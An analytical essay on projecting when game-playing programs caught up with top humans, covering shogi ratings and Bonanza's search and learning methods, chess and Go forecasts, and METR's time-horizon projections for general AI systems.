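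Practice did not guarantee a win either. Funae beat the same version of Tsutsukana in a rematch in December 2013, but Tatsuya Sugai, who had lost to Shueso in March 2014, lost to it again that July despite having eight hours on his clock.

### When programs caught up

The matches offer several candidates for the parity date, and none is free of problems.

| Candidate | Event | Main weakness as a parity date |
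|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | GPS Shogi beats Miura | One game, on exceptional hardware |
| April 2014 | Programs win the series 4–1 | Opponents on average at least 190 points below Habu |
| February 2015 | Programs have caught up, according to the analysis cited by Matsubara | Apparently a projection |
| May 2016 | Ponanza beats Yamasaki 2–0 | Two games, against a player outside the top ten of 2014 |
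| April 2017 | Ponanza beats the Meijin | The date depended on when a Meijin would play |

The third candidate comes from the society's statement ending its project, which Matsubara submitted on 11 September 2015 and the society's magazine printed in its November issue. He argued briefly that programs had done at least as well as the professionals in the matches. The programs' record of nine wins, five losses and a draw supports this, but only for the professionals who played.

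Matsubara relied on Kotani's analysis for the stronger claim about top professionals. That analysis was a two-page article in a retrospective on the 2014 series, so it could not have taken the professionals' 2015 win into account. Matsubara evidently did not think that win changed the conclusion. Takizawa made a similar judgement in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)*, also after the professionals' win.

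The match scores give a date that does not depend on either man. If programs were 109 points behind Habu in spring 2014, the middle of the three team series, and gained 100 points a year, they caught him in spring 2015. The 95% range for the score alone runs from 2013 to 2017, which covers every candidate in the table. Allowing for weaker opponents would move the date later, while allowing for the best program and for the professionals' practice would move it earlier, by a year or more if the best program was 100 points above the average.

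Early 2015 is therefore the most reasonable single date for parity at long time controls, with an uncertainty of about two years either way. April 2013 is probably too early, since the programs of that year won mainly against professionals far below Habu. April 2017 is better taken as the date by which programs had clearly passed the top humans. A program that had drawn level in early 2015 and gained 100 points a year would have been more than 200 points ahead by then, enough to win both games against the Meijin about 60% of the time. The society's statement names a month, but fifteen games are too few to date parity that precisely. Even if every other figure were exact, the error in the score alone would give the date a standard error of about a year.

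### The yearly gain, calculated backwards

Dividing the starting gap by the number of years to parity reverses the original calculation and gives the average yearly gain. All the results in the table are reconstructions. They assume a gap of 750 points, the middle of the ICGA's range, and the table includes starting years after 2002 because the date of that gap is uncertain.

| Gap of 750 points measured in | Parity in 2013 | Parity in 2015 | Parity in 2017 |
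|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 68 a year | 58 a year | 50 a year |
| 2004 | 83 a year | 68 a year | 58 a year |
| 2006 | 107 a year | 83 a year | 68 a year |
| 2010 | 250 a year | 150 a year | 107 a year |

Based on the most likely dates, programs closed the gap at 58 points a year, about three-fifths of the 94 points a year needed to meet the ICGA's target of 2010. The rate from 2002 could have been anywhere from 50 to 68 points a year. A forecaster who assumed in 2002 that programs would gain 100 points a year would have predicted parity three to eight years too early, depending on the parity date.

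The starting year affects the annual gain more than the parity date does. Moving parity from 2013 to 2017 lowers the gain in the first row by about a quarter, while moving the starting year from 2002 to 2010 multiplies the gain by more than two and a half if parity came in 2015. The bottom row is hard to believe because it requires programs to have been 750 points behind only about a year after beating the best amateurs, and then to have gained 150 points a year until 2015.

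Once the starting year is settled, the estimated gain from 2002 to 2015 is 58 points a year, with a standard error of about 9. This assumes standard errors of 100 points for the rating gap and one year for the parity date. Most of the error comes from the size of the gap, whereas in the forecast made in advance most of it came from the yearly gain.

The figure of 58 points a year is the programs' gain relative to the strongest humans. If those humans were improving by 7 points a year, as Yamashita's analysis suggests for the long run, the programs were improving by 65 points a year.

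That is still well below the gain on Shogi Club 24 from 2007 to 2013 of about 118 points a year, or 80 after allowing for drift. Slower progress before 2007 may explain part of the difference. At 80 points a year, programs would have gained 640 points from 2007 to 2015, leaving 110 points of the 750-point gap of 2002 for the years from 2002 to 2007, or 22 a year. At 118 points a year, they would have gained 944 points from 2007 to 2015, more than the whole gap.

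The estimate from Akara's game raises the same problem. If programs were 500 points behind Habu in October 2010 and level in early 2015, they gained about 117 points a year. If they were 750 points behind in 2002, they gained fewer than 30 a year until 2010, although by then they had overtaken the best amateurs. Either Akara was stronger than Matsubara's private estimate implied, or the gap in 2002 was larger than the figure on the ICGA's page. A gap of 1,000 points in 2002 would raise the average gain from 2002 to early 2015 to 77 points a year.

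## Where the yearly gain came from and what ratings mean above human level

Ratings rose by an average of about 58 points a year from 2002 to 2015, probably slowly at first and faster later. Progress came from at least three sources: programs evaluated positions better, programmers began to share code, and computers became faster. Only computer speed grew at a roughly steady rate.

### Full-width search in Bonanza

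In 2004, Hoki decided to write a shogi program that examined every legal move. This was difficult because, with 80 moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 10^19 lines. Chess programmers had found ways to skip most of the work in such a search at little risk, and Hoki's slides show how much these methods save in shogi.

The most important technique is alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move loses a rook to one reply, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), this lets a program search twice as deep if it examines the best moves first. The effective number of moves per position falls from 80 to its square root, about 9.

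Bonanza also used null-move pruning, in which the program tries passing its turn. If its position is still so good that the opponent would never have allowed it, the program stops searching there. Together with stored results for positions that can be reached by different move orders, this cut the theoretical number of moves searched per position to 2.2. Another shortcut, futility pruning, skips moves near the end of a line that cannot raise the score enough to matter. The chess version skipped too few moves in shogi, where the placement of the pieces can count for far more than in chess. Hoki adapted it after noticing that a single move rarely changes the score by much.

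In theory, a program that examined 500,000 positions a second could look 18 moves ahead in one second. In practice, each extra move multiplied the thinking time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame. These factors were higher than the theory predicted but far below 80.

The slides compare how professionals and Bonanza analyzed one position. The professionals concentrated on three moves. Bonanza examined nearly 100 million positions, 43% of them following a rook move outside those three, and then chose one of the professionals' moves. The search was wasteful, but it avoided the risk of a programmer's rule discarding a good move.

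### Learning from game records

A search also needs an evaluation function, which scores the positions at the end of each line. Programmers had mostly tuned theirs by hand. Hoki fitted about 10,000 weights to 60,000 games. The weights covered piece values and many details of piece placement, especially around the kings. Half the games were played by professionals and half came from the Shogi Club 24 server. In most of the server games, a king had advanced into enemy territory.

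The method works as follows:

1. Take a position from a game and note the move that the human played.
2. Search briefly after every legal move and score the results.
3. Count the moves that score at least as well as the human's move.
4. Adjust the weights slightly so that this count, added up over all positions, goes down.
5. Search again with the new weights and repeat.

A count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to tell which way to adjust a weight. Hoki therefore replaced it with a smooth curve. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, give the main part of the sum for a later version as

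*J* = Σ *T*(score of the human's move − score of the other move), where *T*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(*ax*))

The sum runs over every alternative move in every position. With *a* set to 0.0273, an alternative adds 0.06 to the total if it scores 100 points below the human's move, 0.5 if it scores the same, and 0.94 if it scores 100 points above. A pawn is worth a little over 100 of these points, which are unrelated to Elo ratings. In each round the method moves each weight one small step in the direction that lowers *J*.

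The method needs two safeguards. Doubling every weight would leave the choice of moves unchanged, so Hoki fixed the total value of the pieces. He also added a penalty for large weights. When Hoki and Kaneko left out the penalty in their largest version, agreement with the training games kept rising, but after about 50 rounds agreement with other games began to fall because the weights were fitting accidents of the training games.

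Some of the results make obvious sense to a shogi player. The weights in Hoki's slides make a rook worth almost seven pawns, and they give a bonus for holding up to four pawns in hand but a penalty for five or more. Other results make no sense, because the games contained too few examples. For a king on one square that it seldom visits, the value of an enemy rook varies between −400 and +350 depending on the rook's square. The odd king move that Yonenaga tried against Bonkras in 2012 may have exploited this kind of weakness.

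Hoki wrote in his 2006 paper on the method, *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation*, that he knew of no earlier automatic method that had proved practical for chess or related games. Researchers had tried similar ideas in chess, but one of the best-known attempts, by Gerald Tesauro, adjusted fewer than 200 weights. By 2013, when Bonanza won its second championship, its evaluation function had more than 40 million weights. Hoki and Kaneko fitted them to about 48,000 games in a week on one workstation, and the program then chose the human's move in 37% of test positions.

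Hoki and Kaneko also measured how much strength the learning added. They played a program with a simpler evaluation function, which had about 61,000 weights, against the 2008 version of GPS Shogi, which had mostly hand-tuned weights. Both programs examined the same number of positions per move. Learning raised the simpler program's score from 11% to 59%, a gain of about 410 Elo points without faster hardware. Most of that gain made up for a poor start, since a score of 59% puts the program just 66 points above the hand-tuned one.

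Learning probably helped shogi programs more than it would have helped chess programs of the time. Hoki and Kaneko knew of no learned evaluation function in chess that matched the best hand-made ones. They note that material counts for less in shogi, so the rest of the evaluation matters more. A projection based on the yearly gain in chess would not have accounted for this difference.

### Shared code and the change of pace

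Hoki released Bonanza as free software in June 2005, and it won the championship in May 2006. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) credits it with revolutionising computer shogi and puts earlier programs at amateur level at best. Other programmers could also learn from published work such as *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi*, in which Kaneko and Yamaguchi used a similar comparison of moves to fit more than 20,000 weights for a strong program.

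From 2005 the championship allowed entrants to build on programs in an official library, and Bonanza's source code was added in 2009. Takizawa counts five entrants that used it in 2011 and ten in 2015, about a quarter of the field. At first the organisers limited how many programs based on the same library could advance, with only one allowed through the second preliminary round in 2011. Takizawa has no doubt that the library raised the standard of play quickly, because newcomers with good ideas no longer had to write everything themselves.

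Takizawa dates the rapid improvement to about 2005, which is too early for Bonanza to have started it. Gekisashi won that year's championship, and the older programs YSS and Gekisashi won again in 2007 and 2008. Learning and shared code more plausibly sustained the faster pace than started it.

Whatever caused the change in pace, a forecaster in 2007 who extended the reconstructed gain of 22 points a year from 2002 to 2007 would have expected the remaining 640 points to take until 2036, putting parity 21 years too late. Noticing the mistake would have taken about two years at the later pace of 80 points a year. If each year's rating has a typical error of 60 points, the best program has to rise about 120 points above the old trend line before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

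### Faster computers

The 2013 and 2014 series against professionals look like a test of how much hardware matters. GPS Shogi used 667 computers in 2013. In 2014, a limit of one six-core machine cut Ponanza's speed from about 30 million positions a second to about 3 million. The programs won both series.

At the rate measured in chess, running at a tenth of the speed would have lowered Ponanza's rating by 242 points. Ponanza still beat Nobuyuki Yashiki, a professional 9-dan. The win shows that one ordinary computer was enough to beat a strong professional, but not that hardware was unimportant, because a program that started 300 points ahead of its opponent would still win 58% of the time after dropping 242 points.

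GPS Shogi's 667 computers gave it less than a 667-fold gain in effective speed. Alpha-beta search uses earlier results to decide which lines to skip, so computers working in parallel often examine lines that a single computer would have skipped. Applying the chess rate to the full factor of 667 would give a bonus of 680 points, which is certainly too much.

The annual championship has no limit on hardware. Takizawa (2019) reports in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)* that YaneuraO won that year on 52 cores, ahead of Kristallweizen on 240 and Tanu-King on 249. All eight finalists used the YaneuraOu module, which its author had shared with other programmers before he entered a program himself. If each doubling of the cores were worth 73 points, as in chess, Kristallweizen's hardware should have given it a lead of about 160 points over YaneuraO. The two programs drew their game and both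 finished on 5½ out of 7. YaneuraO's evaluation or settings may have made up the difference, but seven games are too few to rule out luck.

If faster hardware added about 34 points a year to shogi programs' ratings, as it did in chess, it accounted for about half of the 65 points a year they gained from 2002 to 2015, and less than a third of the 118 points a year they gained on Shogi Club 24 from 2007 to 2013.

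### Points gained from deeper search

Hoki and Kaneko tested search in shogi itself. They played Bonanza against a copy that searched one move less deeply, and then against a copy that searched to the same depth with an older, smaller evaluation function. Each score comes from about a thousand games and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The rating differences below come from applying the Elo formula to these scores.

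| Moves ahead | Score against the shallower copy | Gain from one more move | Score against the older evaluation | Gain from the better evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 478 points | 77% | 210 points |
| 4 | 82% | 263 points | 77% | 210 points |
| 6 | 78% | 220 points | 81% | 252 points |
| 8 | 78% | 220 points | 84% | 288 points |

The gain from an extra move falls by about half and then levels off. An extra move took three to five times as long in the version that Hoki's slides describe, so the last row works out to 95 to 139 points per doubling of search time, compared with 206 to 302 in the first row. Returns to search shrank as the program became stronger, but almost all of the fall came at depths too shallow for any serious program to use in a match. These results stop at eight moves, so they do not show what happens to much stronger programs.

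Even the lower figure of 95 points per doubling is above the chess rate of 73. With computing power growing 38% a year, 95 to 139 points per doubling would add 44 to 65 points a year. The top of that range would explain the whole gain from 2002 to 2015, leaving nothing for learning or shared code to explain. The figures per doubling are likely high because a program does unusually well against a shallower copy of itself, since it searches everything the copy searches and a little more.

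*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. It tested weak shogi programs with search budgets that doubled repeatedly from 100 to 1,600 simulations. Search helped them greatly against versions of themselves without search, but the program with a trained neural network scored 0% against the strong engine YaneuraOu at every budget.

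The last column of the table shows that the better evaluation function added 210 points when programs searched two moves ahead and 288 when they searched eight. Faster computers, which could search further ahead, therefore made the programmers' work add more points. This makes the yearly gain hard to divide between hardware and software, because adding separate gains for each would count some points twice or miss them.

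### AlphaZero, NNUE and deep learning

In 2017 the research company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Elmo, the reigning computer champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. AlphaZero had learned shogi entirely by playing against itself. Its score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points, with a 95% range of about 300 to 550, allowing only for chance in the game results.

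The lead also depends on the conditions of the match. Each side had a fixed one minute per move. AlphaZero ran its large neural network on chips that Google had designed for such networks, while Elmo ran on ordinary processors, so there is no neutral way to give the two programs equal hardware. At Bonanza's rate of 95 to 139 points per doubling, Elmo would have needed a computer 7 to 19 times as fast to match AlphaZero, and a faster one still if the gain per doubling shrinks at that strength. A different time control or a different computer for Elmo could easily have changed the lead by a year's progress.

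The next big advance, efficiently updatable neural networks (NNUE), ran on ordinary processors. *PAWN* (2026) dates their introduction in computer shogi to 2018. Chess programmers adopted them later. Bonanza's evaluation function adds up weights, so each feature of a position contributes the same amount whatever else is on the board. A neural network can let the value of one feature depend on others, but it normally needs far more calculation.

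NNUE reduces that calculation with a method that Bonanza already used. At most 2,800 of Bonanza's 40 million features are present in any position, and a move changes only some of them, so the program can subtract the weights of the features that disappear and add those of the new ones. NNUE updates the first and largest layer of a small network in the same way, which makes it fast enough for an alpha-beta search that examines millions of positions a second.

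The published measurements of NNUE's gains come from related games. In chess, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* puts Stockfish 12, the first official version with NNUE, about 130 points above Stockfish 11 on engine rating lists. In Chinese chess, *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) reports a gain of about 100 points and a 65% score against the same engine using its hand-made evaluation. The hand-made evaluation was very simple, so this result is weak evidence of how much NNUE added to a sophisticated shogi program.

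Engines with larger networks, usually run on graphics processors, have developed alongside NNUE. They examine fewer positions and use the network to suggest moves as well as score positions. The best known in shogi is dlshogi, which finished 17th in the second preliminary round in 2019 and won the championship in 2022 and 2023.

Neither approach has clearly won. Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, reports that the NNUE program "Hey, you wanna be a CSA member?" and dlshogi both scored 5½ out of 7, and that the NNUE program took the title on a tiebreak despite losing to dlshogi. In May 2026 the newcomer Hisui also won on a tiebreak, ahead of Ryfamate, in a field of 55. AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), a machine-written summary that spells the winner's name differently, puts dlshogi third. With margins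 this small, the championship winner is a doubtful choice for "the best program" of the year.

### Ratings from games between engines

Ratings on floodgate, the server for programs, have kept rising. In June 2014 NineDayFever was rated 3316. In June 2026 a test version of the program Suisho reached 4319, according to its server page, *Suisho11beta v922dev pet1204 16T+5a51531*. That is a gain of 1,003 points in twelve years, or about 84 a year. If these ratings are taken at face value, programs have improved about as fast since passing humans as they did before.

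Part of that gain comes from hardware. Labels on the server suggest how many processor threads or cores an entry uses, and the Suisho 11 entry at 4319 is labeled 16T. Another version, labeled 8T, appears at 4170 in the opponents' list of *E L Tab 02+cb2c850*. A third, labeled 4c, had 3891 on its own page, *62KIN Suisho11 4c+5aa622c*. The three ratings span 428 points, or five years of progress at the apparent pace, though the versions also differ in other ways. An entry whose label refers to a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, was at 3731 in July 2026.

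A fairer comparison uses old and new programs on similar computers in the same months. In July 2026, a version of Qhapaq whose label refers to the 2019 championship, where the program came fifth, was rated 3853 on what appear to be eight cores. The 8T version of Suisho was rated 317 points higher. If the two computers were about equally fast, seven years of better software added 45 points a year. The gain by the best program was probably smaller, because Qhapaq was not the best program of 2019.

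Errors can also build up along the scale. The best Suisho entry is 2,169 points above floodgate's fixed point, a 2008 version of GPS Shogi. That gap corresponds to odds of about 260,000 to 1, so Suisho's rating depends on a chain of intermediate programs. Suppose the chain has eleven links of about 200 points, each based on 100 games. The standard error is then about 41 points for each link and about 135 for the whole chain. A server with many overlapping chains will have a smaller error. But more games would not remove an error in the Elo formula itself, and a 10% error on every link would add up to more than 200 points.

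The records of individual programs give some reason for caution. Most of Suisho's 157 wins came against programs rated more than 700 points below it. Against the five opponents rated above 4000, it won 28 games and lost 14, which fits a rating of about 4240. That is 79 points below the official figure, though within the margin of error. One of the five, Sora_Ginko, was rated 88 points below Suisho but won eight of their fourteen games.

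Giving each program a single rating also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Sora_Ginko beat the program E_L_Tab_02 by 35 games to 3, while Allihn_Condenser beat it by 21 to 16. Those results alone would put Sora_Ginko 380 points above Allihn_Condenser, but their ratings differ by 126. Luck probably accounts for some of the discrepancy, and some programs may be awkward opponents for others.

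Human opponents differ even more, and hardly anyone can now measure a gain against them. A professional rated 650 points below a program would score 2.3% against it. If the program improved by 130 points, as Stockfish did with NNUE, that score would fall to 1.1%. The professional would have to play about 900 games against each version to distinguish the change from luck. Professionals who watched the championships in 2019 and 2024 said that the top programs had passed the top human level, but did not estimate by how much.

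### The first move, draws and opening books

Moving first used to matter little in computer shogi. Takizawa's figures for the championship finals combine five events at a time, or 140 games. The first player won 49% of decisive games in the five events ending in 2013 and 58% in the five ending in 2024, which is equivalent to an advantage of about 55 rating points. The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* gives a winning rate of 83.9% for the first player in the final league of 2026.

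That league had only 28 games. The first player's share in a single final has ranged from 32% in 2012 to 68% in several other years, but 83.9% is still far above that range. It corresponds to an advantage of about 290 points, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 460.

A large first-move advantage makes programs look closer in strength than they are. Suppose one program is 100 points stronger than another and they take turns moving first. If the first move is worth 55 points, the stronger program scores 64%, which still looks like a lead of 98 points. If the first move is worth 290 points, the stronger program wins 90% of its games when it moves first and only 25% when it moves second. Its overall score is 58%, which looks like a lead of 55 points. To recover the other 45 points, a rating method would have to account for who moved first.

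Draws have a similar effect. They made up 0.7% of games in the finals of the five championships up to 2013 and 10% in the five up to 2024. If a tenth of all games end in a draw regardless of who is playing, a lead of 100 points looks like 90. The effect is much larger in chess. In 2017 AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, but its score corresponded to a lead of only 100 points.

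Some draws do not reflect equal play. Since 2015 the championship has declared a game drawn when it reaches a fixed number of moves. The average final game lasted about 140 moves until 2017 and has lasted 175 to 190 since. In 2019 the programmer of YaneuraO expected that a draw in the last round might be enough for the title, so he set the program to place a high value on repeating moves. It drew that game.

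Opening books, stores of moves that a program can play without searching, make the ratings harder still to interpret. A program with a better book can gain points without playing any better in an unfamiliar position. Programmers are still trying to gain strength from stored analysis. *A Performance Improvement Method for Shogi AI Using a Reasoning Database* (2026), for example, proposes a database that different AI programs update. If books eventually contain a reliable win for the first player, two programs that both have it in their books will score 50% against each other, however much they differ in other positions. People at the 2026 championship were already worried that an AI might find such a strategy. In 2024, Takizawa thought a complete solution of shogi was still a very long way off.

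## The same projection in chess, Go and general AI systems

Chess is a better test of the calculation than shogi. The best human players have official Elo ratings, and from 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. In 2000 it used games against humans to adjust its scale to match human ratings. Even so, people date parity anywhere from 1997 to 2006 because they disagree about what counts as parity.

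### Parity in 1997, 2002 or 2006

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. If equal players draw half their games, a machine as strong as Kasparov would do at least that well in 39% of six-game matches. After the match, Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, which is a weaker claim than saying it had passed Kasparov.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings instead and finds that programs passed the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list. The highest rating any human had achieved by then was Kasparov's 2851.

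The two dates also refer to different kinds of machine. Deep Blue was built around special chess chips, whereas the Swedish association tested programs that people could run at home. The best program on its list at the end of 1997, HIARCS 6.0, was rated 2418, more than 400 points below Kasparov's record. Much of the nine-year difference is therefore the time it took ordinary computers and better software to make up for Deep Blue's hardware.

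Matches between commercial programs and top players suggest a date in between. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists three from 2002 and 2003. Deep Fritz played Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, and Kasparov played Deep Junior and Fritz X3D. All three matches were drawn, so the programs scored 9 points from 18 games. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

The date of the rating crossover is inexact because it depends on how the Swedish list's ratings are linked to human ratings. The best program had already passed Kasparov's record by the end of 2002 if the list rated programs 100 points too low, but didn't pass it until 2008 if the list rated them 100 points too high. The error is lopsided because the top rating rose by only 49 points between 2002 and 2005.

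### Chess forecasts made in advance

David Levy, an international master who had won bets against computer scientists about the strength of chess programs, made a projection much like the ones for shogi. In Phelps's newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), Jay Whitley reports that in 1986 Levy extended the trend in programs' 1967–1985 performance ratings. The projection reached world champion level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory and twelve years before the rating crossover.

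*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) projected from search speed instead. The team had built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, and planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. Each further move of search depth multiplied the number of positions by about six, so a thousandfold increase in speed would let the machine search nearly four moves deeper. Programs had gained about 200 rating points for each extra move, which implied a gain of roughly 770 points. Deep Thought had been performing at just over 2600, and the team expected its successor to play at about 3400, or 500 points above Kasparov's record. With other improvements, they thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

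Deep Blue took five years longer than projected, and its score against Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a lead of 58 points, about 440 short of the projected 500. It was meant to look 14 or 15 moves ahead, but a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan discusses, puts it at 13. At 200 points a move, that difference accounts for 200 to 400 points of the shortfall. The remaining gap suggests that extra depth was worth less than 200 points a move at that level, although the estimate of the lead has a large margin of error because the match lasted only six games.

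Earlier experiments had given reason to doubt the projection. Ken Thompson had found a steady gain of 200 points for each extra move of search depth when he played his program Belle against itself, but a later experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven moves. Hans Berliner, whose program Hitech was a rival of Deep Thought, ran similar tests and concluded that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan places Deep Blue's strength between Berliner's pessimistic forecast and the projected rating of 3400.

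Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, assumes that each doubling of speed adds only 40 points, whereas the Deep Thought team's projection works out at 80. Robinson projects five years ahead from 1990 and allows for a machine 7,500 times as fast as Deep Thought. That is about thirteen doublings, which add about 500 points and give a rating near 3000. At 40 points per doubling, the Deep Thought team's thousandfold increase in speed would have put the new machine about 100 points above Kasparov's record instead of 500, much closer to what happened.

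The newsgroup thread also reports a survey taken at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. The survey asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would be able to beat the world champion. The table compares their answers with the calculated projections.

| Made in | Forecast | Date | Error if Deep Blue's win is the test | Error if the rating crossover is the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
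| 1986 | Levy, from ratings | 1994 | 3 years too early | 12 years too early |
| 1989 | Survey, median | about 2000 | 3 years too late | 6 years too early |
| 1989 | Survey, mean | 2005 | 8 years too late | 1 year too early |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues, from search speed | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years too early | 14 years too early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, from judgement | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late | 4 to 14 years too late |

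The mean leaves out anyone who answered "never", as at least one person did. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the date his own trend line gave. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994, and Larry Kaufman said 1995.

Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the survey. By 1993 he had postponed his date by at least ten years because programs could not tell whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness. He thought such gaps in their knowledge would keep them from beating Kasparov unless they could overwhelm him tactically. Deep Blue beat him four years later. Knowing the difficulties better than almost anyone seems to have made Hyatt's forecast worse.

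Another participant, Steven Edwards, had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. Hitech did so about a year early. Edwards then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995, either by rating or by winning a match. He lost, as programs met one criterion two years late and the other eleven years late.

### Dividing the gap on the Swedish list

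The projection can also be tested on the Swedish list, which is a long, regular series. The best program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984, and the best was rated 2337 at the end of 1996, a gain of 59 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 514 points to Kasparov's 2851 would take 8.7 years, which puts parity in the autumn of 2005. Rybka passed him in the middle of 2006. Nobody could have made exactly this calculation in 1996, because Kasparov reached 2851 only later and the adjustment to human ratings came in 2000.

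The projection is also sensitive to its starting date. The best rating rose by 196 points in 1985 alone, more than a decade before the forecast. Starting the calculation at the end of that year lowers the gain to 46 points a year and delays the parity date by over two years, to early 2008.

Short periods are a much worse guide to how quickly software is improving. The top rating rose by 303 points in 2008 and then by only 3 points in the next five years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the series from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and counts the 2008 jump as four years of progress. The association had introduced faster test computers at the same time as a new version of Rybka. The average program on the list gained about 120 points, which leaves roughly 180 points for the new version.

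### One handicap stone a year in Go

Go had no comparable rating list that connected programs to professionals, so people judged programs mainly by handicap games and measured the gap in stones.

In 2013 a top professional played two games against Go programs, giving them a four-stone handicap in each, and won one. O Meien discussed the result that October and said programs had gained about one stone a year since adopting Monte Carlo methods. These programs play out a huge number of games from the current position, partly at random, and choose moves that lead to more wins.

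Programs that were four stones behind and gained one stone a year would catch up in 2017. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½, which shortens the wait to three and a half years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, 4–1 without a handicap in March 2016. The projection was therefore wrong by about a year at most, a smaller error than that of either calculated projection in chess.

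But the steady progress on which the date was based had stalled by the time O wrote, since programs had already beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012. A forecast using only the latest year would have had a yearly gain of zero and no parity date. O doubted that the existing approach could ever produce an even contest with professionals, and he still could not imagine a professional losing one.

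He saw three ways in which programs might close the gap: better Monte Carlo methods, a combination of several programs, or the sudden appearance of an approach nobody could yet imagine. AlphaGo combined the first and the last. It kept a Monte Carlo search but used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. According to computer-go.info, Go programmers began to consider deep neural networks late in 2014. If the leading programs had improved little until then, programs closed most of the four-stone gap in less than a year and a half.

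AlphaGo also had far more hardware. It used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors in a match in October 2015, while programs at an event eleven months earlier ran on laptops with two cores. A projection for programs on ordinary computers could have been accurate and still have failed to predict AlphaGo's strength.

Progress in Go had stalled before. At the end of 1997, three apprentice professionals each gave Handtalk, the leading program, an eleven-stone handicap, and Handtalk won two of the games. On the scale that computer-go.info uses, this puts Handtalk at about 6-kyu, 14 stones below a top professional. The gap in 2013 was four stones. If it had been closing by one stone a year, it was 13 or 14 stones in about 2003, almost the same as in 1997. These are rough figures from very few games, and they assume that a stone means the same at every level. But they fit the site's account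 that from about 2000 to 2006 faster processors did little for Go programs, which had no good way to use them. A chess-style projection from computing power would have failed for those years.

The choice of professional matters in Go too. The site treats one professional grade as a third of a stone, so a professional 1-dan and a 9-dan are nearly three stones apart. At one stone a year, that is nearly three years of progress.

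A shogi programmer told O that Go programs in 2013 were about where shogi programs had been ten years earlier, and that he expected them to get past each obstacle as shogi programs had. Taken literally, this puts parity in Go in about 2025, ten years after parity in shogi and nine years after Lee Sedol's defeat. He was right that Go programs would get past the obstacle, but his analogy gave a much less accurate date than counting stones did.

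### METR's time horizon

General AI systems do not play matches against a champion, so there is no obvious human rating to subtract from. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

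The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters measure its progress by the time it takes to double. The calculation is otherwise the same as dividing a rating gap by a yearly gain. For a current horizon *H*, a target horizon *K* and a doubling time *T*,

*t* = *T* × log₂(*K*/*H*)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31 times as long. To reach that length, the horizon must double almost exactly five times. The table shows how long this would take at three doubling times that METR fitted to different periods. The projections are reconstructions and count from the model's release in November 2025.

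| Period fitted | Doubling time | Years to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.7 | summer 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 | autumn 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.2 | early 2027 |

Every row uses the same starting value and target, and all three doubling times come from one set of measurements. The choice of period alone moves the projected date by almost a year and a half.

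A longer period gives more data, but it can hide a change of pace like the one in shogi around 2005. A short period can be just as misleading, as the stalled year in Go shows. Neither case gives a rule for choosing the period, so the forecaster needs some idea of why the pace changed and whether the cause will last.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* offers such an explanation. It estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Once this takes up a sizable share of their spending, they can no longer increase it so quickly. A one-month horizon would arrive 1.5 years after Opus 4.5 at tenfold growth a year, 3.1 years after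 it at threefold, and somewhere in between if growth slows on the way.

METR has also changed its measurements. Its January update used more tasks than the original 2025 version. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend looked a little different. In March METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon delays the projected date by one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one, far less than the choice of period changes it.

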